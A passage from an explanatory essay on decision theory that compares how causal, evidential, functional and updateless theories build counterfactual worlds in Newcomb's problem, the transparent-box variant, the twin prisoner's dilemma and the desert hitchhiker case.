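| Takes one | Takes both | Full | $1,000,000 |
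| Takes both | Takes one | Empty | $0 |
| Takes both | Takes both | Empty | $1,000 |

Each row describes a consistent world. In the last two, the predictor gives the agent's policy an input that the agent itself never receives.

A policy can also involve chance. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) includes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent takes one box with probability p. A predictor with accuracy α reads this policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability

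p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

With the usual payoffs, always taking one box is the best policy when α is above 0.5005, the same threshold as under EDT. The paper uses different payoffs, for which the threshold is 0.55.

When α is 1, this predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability p, but it still isn't perfect in the strong sense. If the agent decides by tossing a coin and the prediction comes from a separate toss, the prediction matches the choice only half the time, and the agent leaves with $1,001,000 in a quarter of cases. We can restore perfect prediction by making the result of the toss part of the input and giving both calls the same result. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, likewise suggest modelling a random policy by letting the agent observe a source of randomness before it decides.

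### Raw counterfactuals and decision counterfactuals

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong calls a world built consistently in this way a raw counterfactual. We start with a causal model of the actual world and replace parts of it until we have a model of another world that could have existed. CDT instead uses what Leong calls decision counterfactuals, which change only the act and its effects.

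He illustrates the difference with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose you actually defect, and we ask what would have happened had you cooperated. In the decision counterfactual, until the moment of choice you are the kind of person who defects, and then you "magically cooperate".

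Leong calls such a world inconsistent because the act doesn't follow from the kind of agent who performs it. Lewis would call the break a small miracle rather than a contradiction, but the predictor would still be wrong.

In most decisions, the shortcut of changing only the agent's choice does no harm. Suppose a commuter who took the bus wonders whether the train would have been faster. In a fully consistent world, she would have to be someone who takes the train, which might mean different habits or a different conversation at breakfast. The timetable would be the same, so changing only her choice gives the same answer. Leong thinks decision counterfactuals are useful because they approximate raw ones. Reworking the whole past would take a lot of effort, and in practical decisions we don't have the data to do it.

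The approximation fails when something that affects the payoff has already responded to the agent. If the railway had predicted each passenger's choice and cancelled the trains of people it expected to take the bus, the commuter could no longer treat the timetable as given. Likewise, in Newcomb's problem, changing the agent's past to fit a different choice also changes what the predictor saw, and therefore what is in the box.

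Raw counterfactuals are ambiguous because many different agents would have taken one box. Some closely resemble the actual agent, while others have different values or a different upbringing. This doesn't matter in the program above, because only the agent's answers affect the payoff. In a richer world, we would have to say which features of the agent to keep. Leong requires the replacement to be similar to the original in certain ways, but admits that he has not yet said which.

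### Why the prediction can change without backward causation

In both runs, the program computes the prediction before the choice, and the choice never feeds into it. The runs differ from the start because we supplied a different policy, so the predictions can differ without the choice affecting anything earlier in time.

Leong argues in *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation* that when we build a counterfactual, we may start with the choice and then adjust the past to fit it. This backward step is part of how we construct the counterfactual. Within the finished world, causes still come before their effects, as they do in ours.

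Leong compares this with a student who has an exam on Friday and must choose between studying and going to the beach. The student believes in determinism and concludes that studying is pointless because the result is already fixed. But the result is fixed partly because the student's decision is fixed. To think about the decision at all, the student has to imagine one world with studying and a pass, and another with the beach and a fail. At most one of these worlds is actual, but that doesn't limit what the other may contain. Most people accept that imagined worlds can have different futures, and Leong argues that they can have different pasts too.

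He therefore thinks it is more accurate to say that a version of me who makes a different choice belongs in a world with a different past. He finds it misleading to say "if I made a different choice, then the past would be different".

Some philosophers define causation in terms of counterfactuals, so someone might object that backward causation just is this kind of dependence. Leong replies that we could then harmlessly concede that one-boxing involves backward causation, because this would no longer imply that anything travels back in time. Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that any signal passes from the act to the prediction. They compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both add 6,288 and 1,048, both display 7,336, though neither affects the other.

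### Cutting the agent out or changing a function's output

Vladimir Nesov, in an exchange with Leong, divided the construction into two phases. The agent first finds and removes every instance of itself from the world, leaving holes. It then fills the holes with a possible act, or with a map from inputs to acts if it expects to receive an input. Everything outside the holes stays fixed. No contradiction arises, because the world no longer contains an agent whose own decision could conflict with the inserted act. Putting the original agent back gives a world equivalent to the original.

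Leong objected that we eventually have to relate such a world to real people. If we fill the holes with refusals to pay, we can work out that the hitchhiker gets no lift, but we also want to know what about the hitchhiker made the driver leave, and an act alone doesn't specify a trait the driver could detect. The five-step construction partly meets this objection by inserting a policy, which a driver could in principle read from a person's psychology or a program's code.

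In FDT, nothing is cut out. The agent keeps its model of the world and changes one variable in it, which stands for the output of its own decision procedure. If x is what the agent has observed and F(x) is the output of its procedure on x, the rule of Yudkowsky and Soares is to choose the act a that maximises

E(V | do(F(x) = a)).

V is the agent's utility, E is its expected value, and "do" means setting a variable by hand and updating everything that depends on it. In the same notation, CDT chooses the act a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x), where ACT is the agent's physical act and OBS is what it has observed.

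Under CDT, the agent changes the act and its effects. Under FDT, it changes the output of its decision function and everything that subjunctively depends on that output, meaning everything determined by computing the same function. This includes the prediction, so with a perfect predictor each act is worth exactly what the program returns for it.

The rules also treat observations differently. A CDT agent who sees the million takes its presence as given when comparing the two acts. An FDT agent uses the observation only to decide which variable to change, which here is the procedure's output on seeing a full box. Let q be the probability that the procedure would take both boxes on seeing an empty one. If the predictor is perfect, taking one box in front of the full box is worth $1,000,000, while taking both is worth q × $1,000. So even while looking at the million, the FDT agent evaluates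 two-boxing by imagining a world in which the box is empty. q is the same in both calculations because FDT's rule changes the output for one input and holds the outputs for all other inputs fixed.

This method removes the conflict between choice and prediction, but it requires the agent to reason from a counterpossible, a supposition that could not have been true. If the agent's procedure in fact returns "one" on this input, it is mathematically impossible for it to return "two", just as it is impossible for 6,288 plus 1,048 to equal 3,159. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions, and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

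Schwarz doesn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares need the agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood. The agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses A in the present problem, which might have been true. They consider a similar variant, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function, but reject it because the predictor would still be forecasting the original function. To keep the forecast accurate, the agent would have to imagine every predictor treating the original function as if it behaved differently, which again requires a counterpossible supposition.

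This objection works if we replace the function only in the agent. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong proposes replacing it in every linked process as well. If the actual function is f, we find another function f′ that gives the other answer, and the predictor then forecasts f′ correctly. We never have to suppose that f returns something it doesn't, because f no longer appears in the imagined world. But we must find every process linked to f and decide how closely f′ should resemble f.

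### Choosing a whole map at once

UDT also uses a world program, and its first version likewise varied only one output at a time. On receiving an input X, the agent worked out what would follow from each possible answer to X and gave the best one. The world programs and the agent's weights on them stayed fixed. *Towards a New Decision Theory* explains that the agent doesn't need to update its probabilities when X arrives. If a program never calls the agent with X and doesn't otherwise depend on its answer to X, that program contributes the same amount to every option, so the agent can ignore it.

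Dai later found a game that seems to defeat this version. Two copies of an agent receive the inputs 1 and 2, and they win only if one answers A and the other answers B. The copy with input 1 can ask what would follow if it answered A, but this doesn't tell it what the same procedure returns on input 2. If the agent chooses a complete map from inputs to outputs, the problem disappears. There are four possible maps, and two of them win:

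- A on 1 and B on 2
- B on 1 and A on 2

Both copies run the same search and break ties in the same way, so they settle on the same winning map.

The formula McAllister gives for UDT describes this later version, which still holds the world and its weights fixed but lets all the agent's outputs vary together. Yudkowsky and Soares also say they prefer to formulate FDT with complete maps, but they use the simpler rule because the difference doesn't affect any of the problems in their paper.

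### Causal graphs that include the policy

A causal graph represents a decision problem as a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects. We intervene on a variable by setting its value directly and ignoring the arrows leading into it. Its effects change accordingly, while its causes keep their old probabilities. The choice of where to intervene therefore determines what we hold fixed.

*Decision theory*, an early essay on such graphs, considers three places to intervene. If we intervene on the act, the prediction does not change. If we intervene on the agent's physical "innards", meaning the circuitry between its senses and its acts, the prediction changes as long as the predictor scanned that circuitry. If we intervene on the output of the abstract algorithm that the agent runs, other systems running the same algorithm also change, even if they have no physical connection with the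 agent.

MacDermott and colleagues make the policy an explicit part of the graph. They pair each ordinary variable with a second one, called a mechanism, which determines how the ordinary variable responds to its causes. The mechanism D̃ for the agent's decision D is the policy. In Newcomb's problem, arrows lead from D̃ to D and to the mechanism behind the prediction. Intervening on D doesn't affect the prediction, but intervening on D̃ changes both the decision and the prediction, so an agent who maximises E(U | do(D̃ = d̃)) takes one box. Intervening on D̃ holds fixed the rules by which everything else responds, including how the predictor turns policies into forecasts.

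With transparent boxes, the agent must switch from the act to the policy and also stop taking its observation as given. If we change the policy but still take it as given that the box is full, the prediction can't vary, and taking both boxes looks $1,000 better again. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory "updateless" if it makes both changes. They combine this distinction with three ways of calculating expected utility to get six theories, which they compare on Newcomb's problem, the transparent version, and a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with the same source code.

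| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT and FDT differ only in the last column. Under updateless CDT, an intervention on your policy changes the program physically running in you, so your twin stays as it was and you do better by defecting. Under FDT, the intervention changes what the shared source code does wherever it runs, so your twin changes too. We don't need this logical notion of dependence to predict what FDT's followers would do in Newcomb's problem, because the policy already affects the prediction physically.

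The physical notion has a practical advantage because we could in principle test it by experiment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest assigning policies to agents at random and observing what happens to them. An experimenter could make some agents one-boxers and others two-boxers, then see whether a predictor's forecasts followed the assigned policies. They know of no comparable way to discover what would follow from changing an abstract function, so they say FDT has an "epistemic problem".

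*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) uses "intervening on the policy" in a much weaker sense, to mean setting each of the agent's future acts to whatever the policy prescribes. The paper proves that this gives the same results as intervening on the acts themselves. A prediction made earlier then stays fixed, so the agent still takes both boxes. To get a consistent world, we have to change the policy before the predictor reads it.

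Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, intervenes further back, on the decision theory that people follow. His model consists of equations that determine each variable from its causes. The payoff is

U = xA + z(1 − Y),

where x is the small sum and z the large one. A is 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 otherwise, and Y is 1 if the predictor forecasts that it will. Background traits such as age and education stay fixed, while the prediction may change with the decision theory.

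Suppose followers of CDT take both boxes and followers of EDT take one. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast when we switch people from EDT to CDT. The switch gains them x and costs them zΔ on average, so they do better under CDT only if Δ < x/z. With the usual sums of x = $1,000 and z = $1,000,000, Δ must be below 0.001. Against a predictor that is perfect in the strong sense, Δ is 1, and EDT does better by $999,000.

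Sjölander's calculation takes the viewpoint of a policy-maker who can influence how a population makes decisions, for example through education. Such a policy-maker could have good reason to discourage people from following CDT. But CDT still recommends taking both boxes to each individual in that population, because interventions on her own act leave the prediction unchanged.

If the predictor uses only traits that don't depend on how people decide, Δ is zero, and CDT does better by the full $1,000. Neal similarly suggests that FDT might recommend two-boxing against a predictor that only sorts people into categories, because there is no model of the agent's decision procedure in the predictor to change.

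## Which other parts of the world change with the agent?

To build a consistent world, we have to find every other process that computes the agent's choice. Outside the standard puzzles, this means separating processes that should change with the agent from those that happen to agree with it. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the two using subjunctive dependence, the relation between systems that compute the same function.

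Two calculators can give the same answer even if they have different designs and no shared history. If aliens on the far side of the universe discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would agree with ours about 6,288 plus 1,048. A cosmic ray could make one calculator display the wrong number, but we could still infer a great deal about either display from the other. Similarly, a predictor's mistakes weaken the dependence between its prediction and the agent's choice but don't remove it.

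Suppose a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays. If the calculator had displayed something else, she would have written something else, so Yudkowsky and Soares treat ordinary causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose also that her calculator and one in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. If she had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, because no shared function determines both colours.

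### A predictor and a lesion

The smoking lesion problem, which goes back to Brian Skyrms, looks like Newcomb's problem but contains no predictor. In an imaginary world, a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. Of people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000.

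If the smokers are exactly the people with the lesion, EDT values refraining at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and smoking at 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. EDT assigns the same values to one-boxing and two-boxing, respectively, against a predictor that is right 99% of the time. So followers of EDT refrain and take one box, while followers of CDT smoke and take both. Followers of FDT smoke and take one box, a combination that Gibbard and Harper argued a rational agent can't consistently choose.

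Yudkowsky and Soares defend the combination by pointing out that the predictor reasons about the agent's decision, while the lesion does not. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* explains that only the act of smoking depends on the output of the agent's decision function, so FDT gives the same result here as CDT.

The difference also shows in which binding commitments a follower of CDT would accept. She would commit to taking one box if the commitment took effect before the prediction, because it would cause the predictor to fill the box. She wouldn't commit to not smoking, even if the commitment took effect before the cancer spread, because it would cost her $1,000 and wouldn't protect her from the cancer.

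Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless call the lesion problem "badly confused". The lesion works through the agent's desires, so she has to choose without knowing what she wants. Also, if everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be evidence of the lesion.

They get a cleaner contrast from a blackmail problem with a perfect predictor. The agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. The predictor finds out whether this is true and sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of these holds:

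- There are no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- There are termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

An agent who pays gets the letter only when her house has no termites, and one who refuses gets it only when her house has them. Followers of EDT pay because, once the letter arrives, paying would prove there are no termites. Under FDT, changing the agent's response to the letter changes whether the letter arrives but not whether the house has termites. If t is the probability of termites, an agent who pays expects to lose $1,000,000 × t + $1,000 × (1 − t), while one who refuses expects to lose $1,000,000 × t. Refusing is therefore better by $1,000 × (1 − t).

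### The twin

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two people who reason in exactly the same way choose in separate rooms.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

The agent's payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box. A follower of CDT treats the twin's choice as fixed, and whatever that choice is, she gets $1,000 more by defecting. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets $1,000. A follower of FDT considers only the two cases in which the choices match, so she cooperates and gets $1,000,000. A follower of EDT also cooperates, because her cooperation is evidence that her twin cooperates.

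Soares (2022) argues in *Notes on "Can you control the past"* that if an algorithm runs in many places, there is no further fact about which instance is really you.

The test with advance commitments doesn't detect the link between the agent's choice and her twin's. A commitment to cooperate has no effect on the twin in the other room, so a follower of CDT would turn it down, just as she turns down the commitment not to smoke. If the twin's choice should change with the agent's, it must be because they compute the same function, so we need a way to tell when two things do.

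### A note that reads "No"

One answer is logical equivalence, which says that a process should change with the agent if we can prove that the two have the same output. Nesov showed that this includes far too much. Suppose the agent's program returns "No" when we run it. The program is then equivalent to the answer "No", just as "6,288 + 1,048" is equivalent to "7,336". But so is a piece of paper that happens to have "No" written on it. When the agent considers saying "Yes", it would have to imagine every spoken or written "No" in the world changing to "Yes".

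Nesov called these spurious dependencies. Comparing complete policies instead of single answers makes accidental matches rarer, but a piece of paper that happened to list the agent's whole policy would still count as a match. He noted that an agent searching the world for copies of itself won't always find such matches. For example, an agent that hasn't yet worked out its answer can't tell that the note agrees with it. However, he considered this a flimsy protection.

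He also suggested that it should matter how we prove the equivalence. We can show that a simulation matches the agent by comparing the two programs step by step, without knowing what either returns. To show that the note matches, we first have to find out the agent's answer. This separates the clear cases, but a predictor might prove what the agent will do by a shortcut, without following the agent's steps. It is unclear whether to treat such a predictor like the simulation or like the note.

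Alternatively, we could require a causal connection by counting a process only if it copied or examined the agent. That excludes the note, but it also excludes the aliens' calculator and any twin who independently came to reason like the agent.

### Predictors that don't model the agent

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that most ways of predicting a choice involve nothing like the agent's algorithm. The predictor might only ask where people come from, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Or it might know what the agent has done before, or have painted a box in her favourite colour. In these cases FDT seems to treat the match between choice and prediction as a mere correlation, so it recommends taking both boxes. But the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason for adopting FDT, and MacAskill doubts that this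 appeal depended on how the predictor works.

Several readers of MacAskill's essay replied that two-boxing is the right choice against such a predictor, because an English participant will never find the million and may as well take the extra $1,000. Abram Demski, who defends FDT, thinks it may recommend two-boxing more often than we would like, but he also suggests that the link can be partial. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and this has something to do with why one of them takes both boxes. If she had taken one box, the rest of that 10% might have done so too. This would change the prediction only if the prediction for Scots was already borderline.

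This objection applies mainly to fallible predictors. If a Scot took both boxes, a forecast based on nationality would stay the same and be wrong, so such a predictor is not perfect in the strong sense. If we stipulate that a predictor is perfect in that sense, its prediction must change with the choice, but we still don't know what else has to change for that to happen.

Neal also thinks that the right choice depends on the predictor's method, though he defends CDT. He argues that participants should take both boxes when a realistic predictor uses statistical patterns, even if it is accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one. But if a nearly perfect predictor simulates the participant's thoughts, and consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulation is conscious too, and the participant can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. Neal argues that even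 CDT then recommends taking one box.

Suppose the participant cares only about how much the real participant takes home, and let s be her probability that she is the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box makes the predictor put in the million. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better when s × $1,000,000 is greater than (1 − s) × $1,000, that is, when s is above about 0.001. Neal adds that if the simulations are somewhat unreliable and the predictor runs several, the participant may do best by choosing at random.

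The argument depends on her doubt about who she is. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) rejects a similar defence of FDT by stipulating that the simulated algorithm isn't conscious. The paper's author is conscious, and so knows that he or she is not the simulation. One reader called this false but doubted that the disagreement could be resolved. The stipulation would undermine Neal's argument for one-boxing, but it wouldn't affect subjunctive dependence, since two calculators give the same answer without either being conscious.

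Neal and FDT's defenders still disagree about cases in which people merely reason alike. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten agents who can each spend $1,000 to vote and will each receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote. If everyone knows that they all follow CDT, nobody votes unless they already expect the others to. Followers of FDT vote because they expect the others to reason as they do. Neal thinks voting in a large election and the prisoner's dilemma are both closer to an "impersonal" version of Newcomb's problem, and he recommends staying at home in the election and defecting in the dilemma.

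If the predictor's method matters, there must be a boundary between the methods for which FDT recommends taking one box and those for which it recommends taking two. MacAskill imagines a physical process that influences both people's choices and the money in the box, then makes it gradually more complicated until it resembles a predictor. At some point a tiny change would switch FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one, which he finds implausible.

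Demski and other readers replied that every theory of choice has such jumps. If two hotels are equally good, a tiny change in price can switch which one we should book. But the hotels then cost nearly the same, so booking the wrong one loses us little. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing against a perfect predictor is better by $999,000 if the prediction depends on the agent's decision, and worse by $1,000 if it doesn't. If a small change in the process created the dependence all at once, the value of one-boxing would jump along with the recommended choice.

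One commenter's version of the reply avoids this by making the agent uncertain which kind of problem she faces. Let d be her probability that the prediction depends on her decision. One-boxing is then better by d × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which changes smoothly with d and passes zero when d is 0.001. However, the reply assumes there is a fact about which kind of problem she faces, and MacAskill denies this too.

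### When do two things run the same algorithm?

MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign when ours wouldn't and omits it when ours would show one. If the sign means the same there as here, the foreign calculator runs a different algorithm, which works out each sum and then reverses the sign of the answer. If people there use the minus sign for positive numbers, it runs the same algorithm as ours in a different notation. MacAskill thinks no fact about the two machines determines which description is correct. If so, no fact determines whether a predictor's simulation runs the participant's algorithm either, and FDT's advice depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

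A commenter replied that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning we can translate each one's states into the other's without losing any structure. An agent who says "two-box" and a simulation that says "deux boîtes" make the same choice. They may also differ in weight, speed and power consumption, but we can ignore these differences unless they matter to the problem.

This deals with differences in notation. But MacAskill also worries that if we can translate freely enough, almost any complicated process counts as running almost any algorithm. If part of the American economy happened to match FDT's algorithm under some translation, imagining a different decision would mean imagining a different economy. This resembles the problem of the note, except that a contrived interpretation creates the match.

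Demski accepts that this is a serious challenge and that a satisfactory account must not link the economy to the agent. He thinks we need facts about computation anyway. For example, if suffering depends on which computations take place, we need those facts to decide whether an organism is suffering. That would give other people a reason to look for an account, but it doesn't provide one.

Another problem, raised by MacDermott and colleagues, is how anyone could discover these links. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Demski argues that in some cases causal structure may be no easier to learn than these links. A robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself would see the other player's moves match its own every time. It might conclude that it controls the other player long before it discovers that they run on separate computers.

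### What the agent knows

Demski also suggests that these links might be partly subjective, like the probabilities an agent assigns. Leong (2018), in *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, develops a similar idea. Two players each choose A or B. Each gets 10 if both choose A, and otherwise both get nothing. Player 1 will in fact choose A. Before choosing, Player 2 hears one of two statements:

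- "You will make the same choice as Player 1."
- "Player 1 will choose A."

After the first statement, Player 2 compares both players choosing A, worth 10, with both choosing B, worth 0. After the second, she compares both choosing A with only her choosing B, which is also worth 0. She chooses A either way, so both statements are true whichever one she hears.

The two cases are physically identical except for what Player 2 hears. Yet in one, she imagines Player 1's choice changing with hers, and in the other she holds it fixed. Leong concludes that such counterfactuals are more about the agent's state of knowledge than about the physical world. If Player 2 heard both statements, only A would be compatible with what she knew, so she would have no alternative to compare it with.

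The example relies on the two comparisons leading to the same choice. With the twin's payoffs, they lead to different choices. An agent who knows only that her twin will choose as she does should cooperate, while one who assumes that the twin will cooperate does better by defecting. But if she defects and her twin chooses as she does, the twin defects too, so her assumption was false.

Leong's view would explain why no fact about two machines themselves settles whether they should change together. But an agent can be wrong about what is connected to her. If a participant believes that the predictor asks only about nationality, but it actually simulates her, she will take both boxes and find the closed one empty. An account based on knowledge still has to explain what would make her belief correct.

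### Which agent should we insert?

Once we know which processes to replace, we still have to choose a replacement, and many different agents would make the same alternative choice. Which one we choose doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem, where the payoffs depend only on outputs.

The choice of replacement agent does matter if the payoffs depend on the agent's code. Suppose that in addition to Newcomb's usual payoffs, a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone who follows EDT. A follower of CDT takes both boxes and wonders what she would have received by taking one. If we replace her with a follower of EDT, the answer is $2,000,000, but if we replace her with a follower of FDT, it is $1,000,000. The same difficulty arises if the payoffs depend on running time. If thinking costs a dollar a second, a program that returns "one" immediately keeps almost the whole million, while one that reaches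 the same answer after an hour pays $3,600.

In such cases the world depends on a program c, so we have to write W(c) instead of W(π). The question "what if she had taken one box?" then has no single answer. We could choose the program most like the actual one, if we first decided which similarities count. We could also choose the program that earns the most, but then we would be asking which program to be instead of which act to choose.

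Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem "fair" if, roughly, the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. They claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem that they know of, but they have no formal definition of fairness, and MacAskill finds the argument weak without one. Demski proposes describing each problem as a single-player game, drawn as a tree of possible moves. Such a tree can't reward an agent for her reasoning, so unfair problems can't arise. However, whoever draws the tree must already know every point where the agent's decision appears, including any inside a predictor.

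Even a rule that looks only at acts can be unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who keeps a copy of Fiona, an agent who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. When we try out different policies for Fiona, we have to change the copy too, so she matches it and is punished whatever she does. The copy stays the same when we try out policies for Carl, who follows CDT, so he may be able to avoid matching it. It would be fairer to make Carl face a copy of himself, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the equivalent problem for another.

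## What does the predictor predict about an agent who could never be there?

A driver who never predicts wrongly leaves every refuser in the desert. He must predict something about each one before he drives off, but it can't be what she does in town, because she never gets there. The transparent boxes raise the same question. When we built worlds for them, the predictor gave each policy the input "full", even if the agent would only ever see an empty box. We need to justify this step.

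### Letting the driver make mistakes

We could give the driver a small chance of error. In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Leong imagines a driver who relies on a random number from 1 to 10,000. If it is 1, he gives the hitchhiker a lift whether or not she would pay. Otherwise, he predicts perfectly. Suppose the number is 120 and he leaves behind a hitchhiker who would refuse to pay. Had it been 1, she would be in town and keep her money, without contradicting the rules. A perfect driver could then predict that she would refuse, because that is what she does when a driver picks her up by mistake.

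The lottery works for hitchhikers who treat all drivers alike. With Leong's payoffs, a hitchhiker who always refuses to pay expects 0.9999 × −1,000,000 = −999,900 in the lottery, while one who always pays gets −50. With a perfect driver, they would get −1,000,000 and −50, so the lottery ranks the two policies correctly.

But an agent may care whether the driver can err. Suppose a hitchhiker pays drivers who can make mistakes and refuses to pay drivers who can't. She pays in the lottery, so a perfect driver who relied on that result would take her to town, where she would refuse to pay, and his prediction would be wrong. A hitchhiker with the reverse policy would refuse in the lottery, so the driver would leave her in the desert even though she would have paid him.

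Making the driver's errors rarer doesn't help, because these hitchhikers respond to whether he can err at all. The driver could instead stay perfect and ask what a hitchhiker would do if she believed he might err. Leong points out that she may still act differently with a driver she knows to be perfect.

### Asking whether she could be in town at all

The driver could predict whether it is logically coherent for the hitchhiker to be in town, instead of predicting an act. He only gives lifts to people who will pay, so he can assume he will be paid whenever the situation is coherent.

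Leong finds it unclear what it would mean, concretely, to be an agent who couldn't coherently be in town. A refuser who says "I commit to not paying in town" is committing to an act in an impossible situation. Saying "I commit to making that situation impossible" is no better, because if she is ever in the situation, it must be possible.

The test also looks circular. We showed that a refuser can't be in town by assuming that she would refuse there. The driver couldn't tell that the situation is incoherent without already knowing what she does in town, which is what we were trying to define.

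### Predicting the response to an input

Leong's own solution separates a situation from the input that represents it. A refuser can't be in town, but she could receive the sights and sounds of a town, as she might in a vivid hallucination. She would respond to that input somehow, even if only by doing nothing or, if she is a program, by crashing, and the driver predicts that response.

The formal version begins with three "world models with holes", which are lists of facts that leave out how the hitchhiker decides. At time 0 she meets the driver in the desert. At time 1 she is in town if he predicted she would pay, and still in the desert if he didn't. She loses 1,000,000 if she ends up in the desert and 50 if she pays.

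| Model | Time | Place | Her act | Prediction | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0 | Desert | Not in town | Varies | 0 |
| w₂ | 1 | Town | Varies | Pay | Varies |
| w₃ | 1 | Desert | Not in town | Don't pay | −1,000,000 |

"Varies" marks a fact that depends on who the hitchhiker is. Each model has a matching sequence of observations, in which Leong includes the rules of the problem, as though an oracle had stated them directly.

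- o₁: the rules, then the desert at time 0
- o₂: the rules, the desert at time 0, then the town at time 1
- o₃: the rules, the desert at time 0, then the desert at time 1

Three functions connect the observations, the models and the acts:

- f takes a sequence of observations and returns a whole number that serves as a label for a world model. Here f(o₁) = 1, f(o₂) = 2 and f(o₃) = 3. Every hitchhiker has the same f.
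- m takes a label and returns the model it stands for, so m(2) = w₂.
- d is the hitchhiker's decision algorithm. It takes a label and returns an act.

The labels keep d from having to operate on a contradictory world. A refuser can't exist in w₂, but her decision algorithm can still take the number 2 and return an act. If she did receive o₂, she could infer that her model of the problem rules this out, but the model might be wrong, so she would still need a response. "I won't pay in town" now has a clear meaning as a commitment to act in a certain way on receiving certain observations.

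Leong can then define the counterfactual. Let o be a sequence of observations, d₀ a decision algorithm that is consistent with receiving it, and d₁ one that isn't. The model w = m(f(o)) is a consistent world for an agent with d₀. What an agent with d₁ would do in w is, by definition,

d₁(f(o)).

For the hitchhiker, d₀ could be "always pay", d₁ "never pay", and o the sequence o₂. Since f(o₂) = 2, a driver is perfect if his prediction equals d(2) for every hitchhiker. If d(2) is "pay", he takes her to town, where she observes o₂, pays, and ends with −50. If d(2) is "don't pay", he leaves her behind, and she observes o₃ and ends with −1,000,000. His prediction can't fail, because anyone he takes to town receives the same input there that he used in his prediction.

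This also covers the hitchhiker who pays only fallible drivers. The rules are part of o₂, so her response to o₂ is her response to a driver who can't err. She refuses to pay, so he leaves her in the desert.

The guarantee depends on how finely we describe the input. Suppose someone pays if she arrives by day but not if she arrives at night. If f gives both arrivals the label 2, no decision algorithm can represent her. Leong says that when several sequences of observations lead to the same model, we need to add the missing detail to the models. Even details that seem irrelevant to the problem must be included, because they may affect how agents respond to inputs they could never consistently receive.

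### Compatible agents, and what UDT already contained

In a follow-up, *A Short Note on UDT*, Leong calls a situation conditionally consistent if some agents can be in it and others can't. Agents who can be in it are compatible with it, and those who can't are incompatible. When the driver predicts perfectly, being in town is conditionally consistent because people who pay are compatible with it and people who refuse aren't.

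A compatible agent's response to the input is what she does in the situation, while the way an incompatible agent would respond is why the driver leaves her behind. But responses don't explain who gets a lift if the driver rescues only agents that run particular source code, and Leong says that UDT isn't designed for such problems.

Leong wrote the follow-up after rereading a description of UDT and finding that it already used something very similar. An agent that follows UDT chooses a map from inputs to outputs and models situations separately. The main difference is that UDT models situations with a "mathematical intuition function" that maps an input to a probability distribution over histories, while Leong's f maps an input to a single model.

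Leong now sees his contribution as exploring a part of UDT that people rarely examine. The agent's map includes actions for observations the agent could not make without contradiction, and a predictor uses those entries. He suggests extending the method to questions such as "what if the 1000th digit of pi were even?" by asking how an agent would respond if told that it was even. That would avoid the contradiction, but he admits it gives few hints about how to solve such problems in general.

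### Four policies and three predictors

If a predictor forecasts the response to an input, the rules have to say which input. In the version of the transparent boxes credited to Gary Drescher, the input is the sight of a full box. Dawn Drescher (2022), in *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, considers predictors that test a different input or more than one. The table shows what each policy earns against three of these predictors. The last one tests both inputs and fills the box only if the agent would take one box in both cases.

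| If full / if empty | Tests "full" | Tests "empty" | Tests both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One / one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One / both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Both / one | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| Both / both | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The first column gives the payoffs we worked out earlier. Against that column's predictor, only agents with the first two of the four policies are compatible with a full box.

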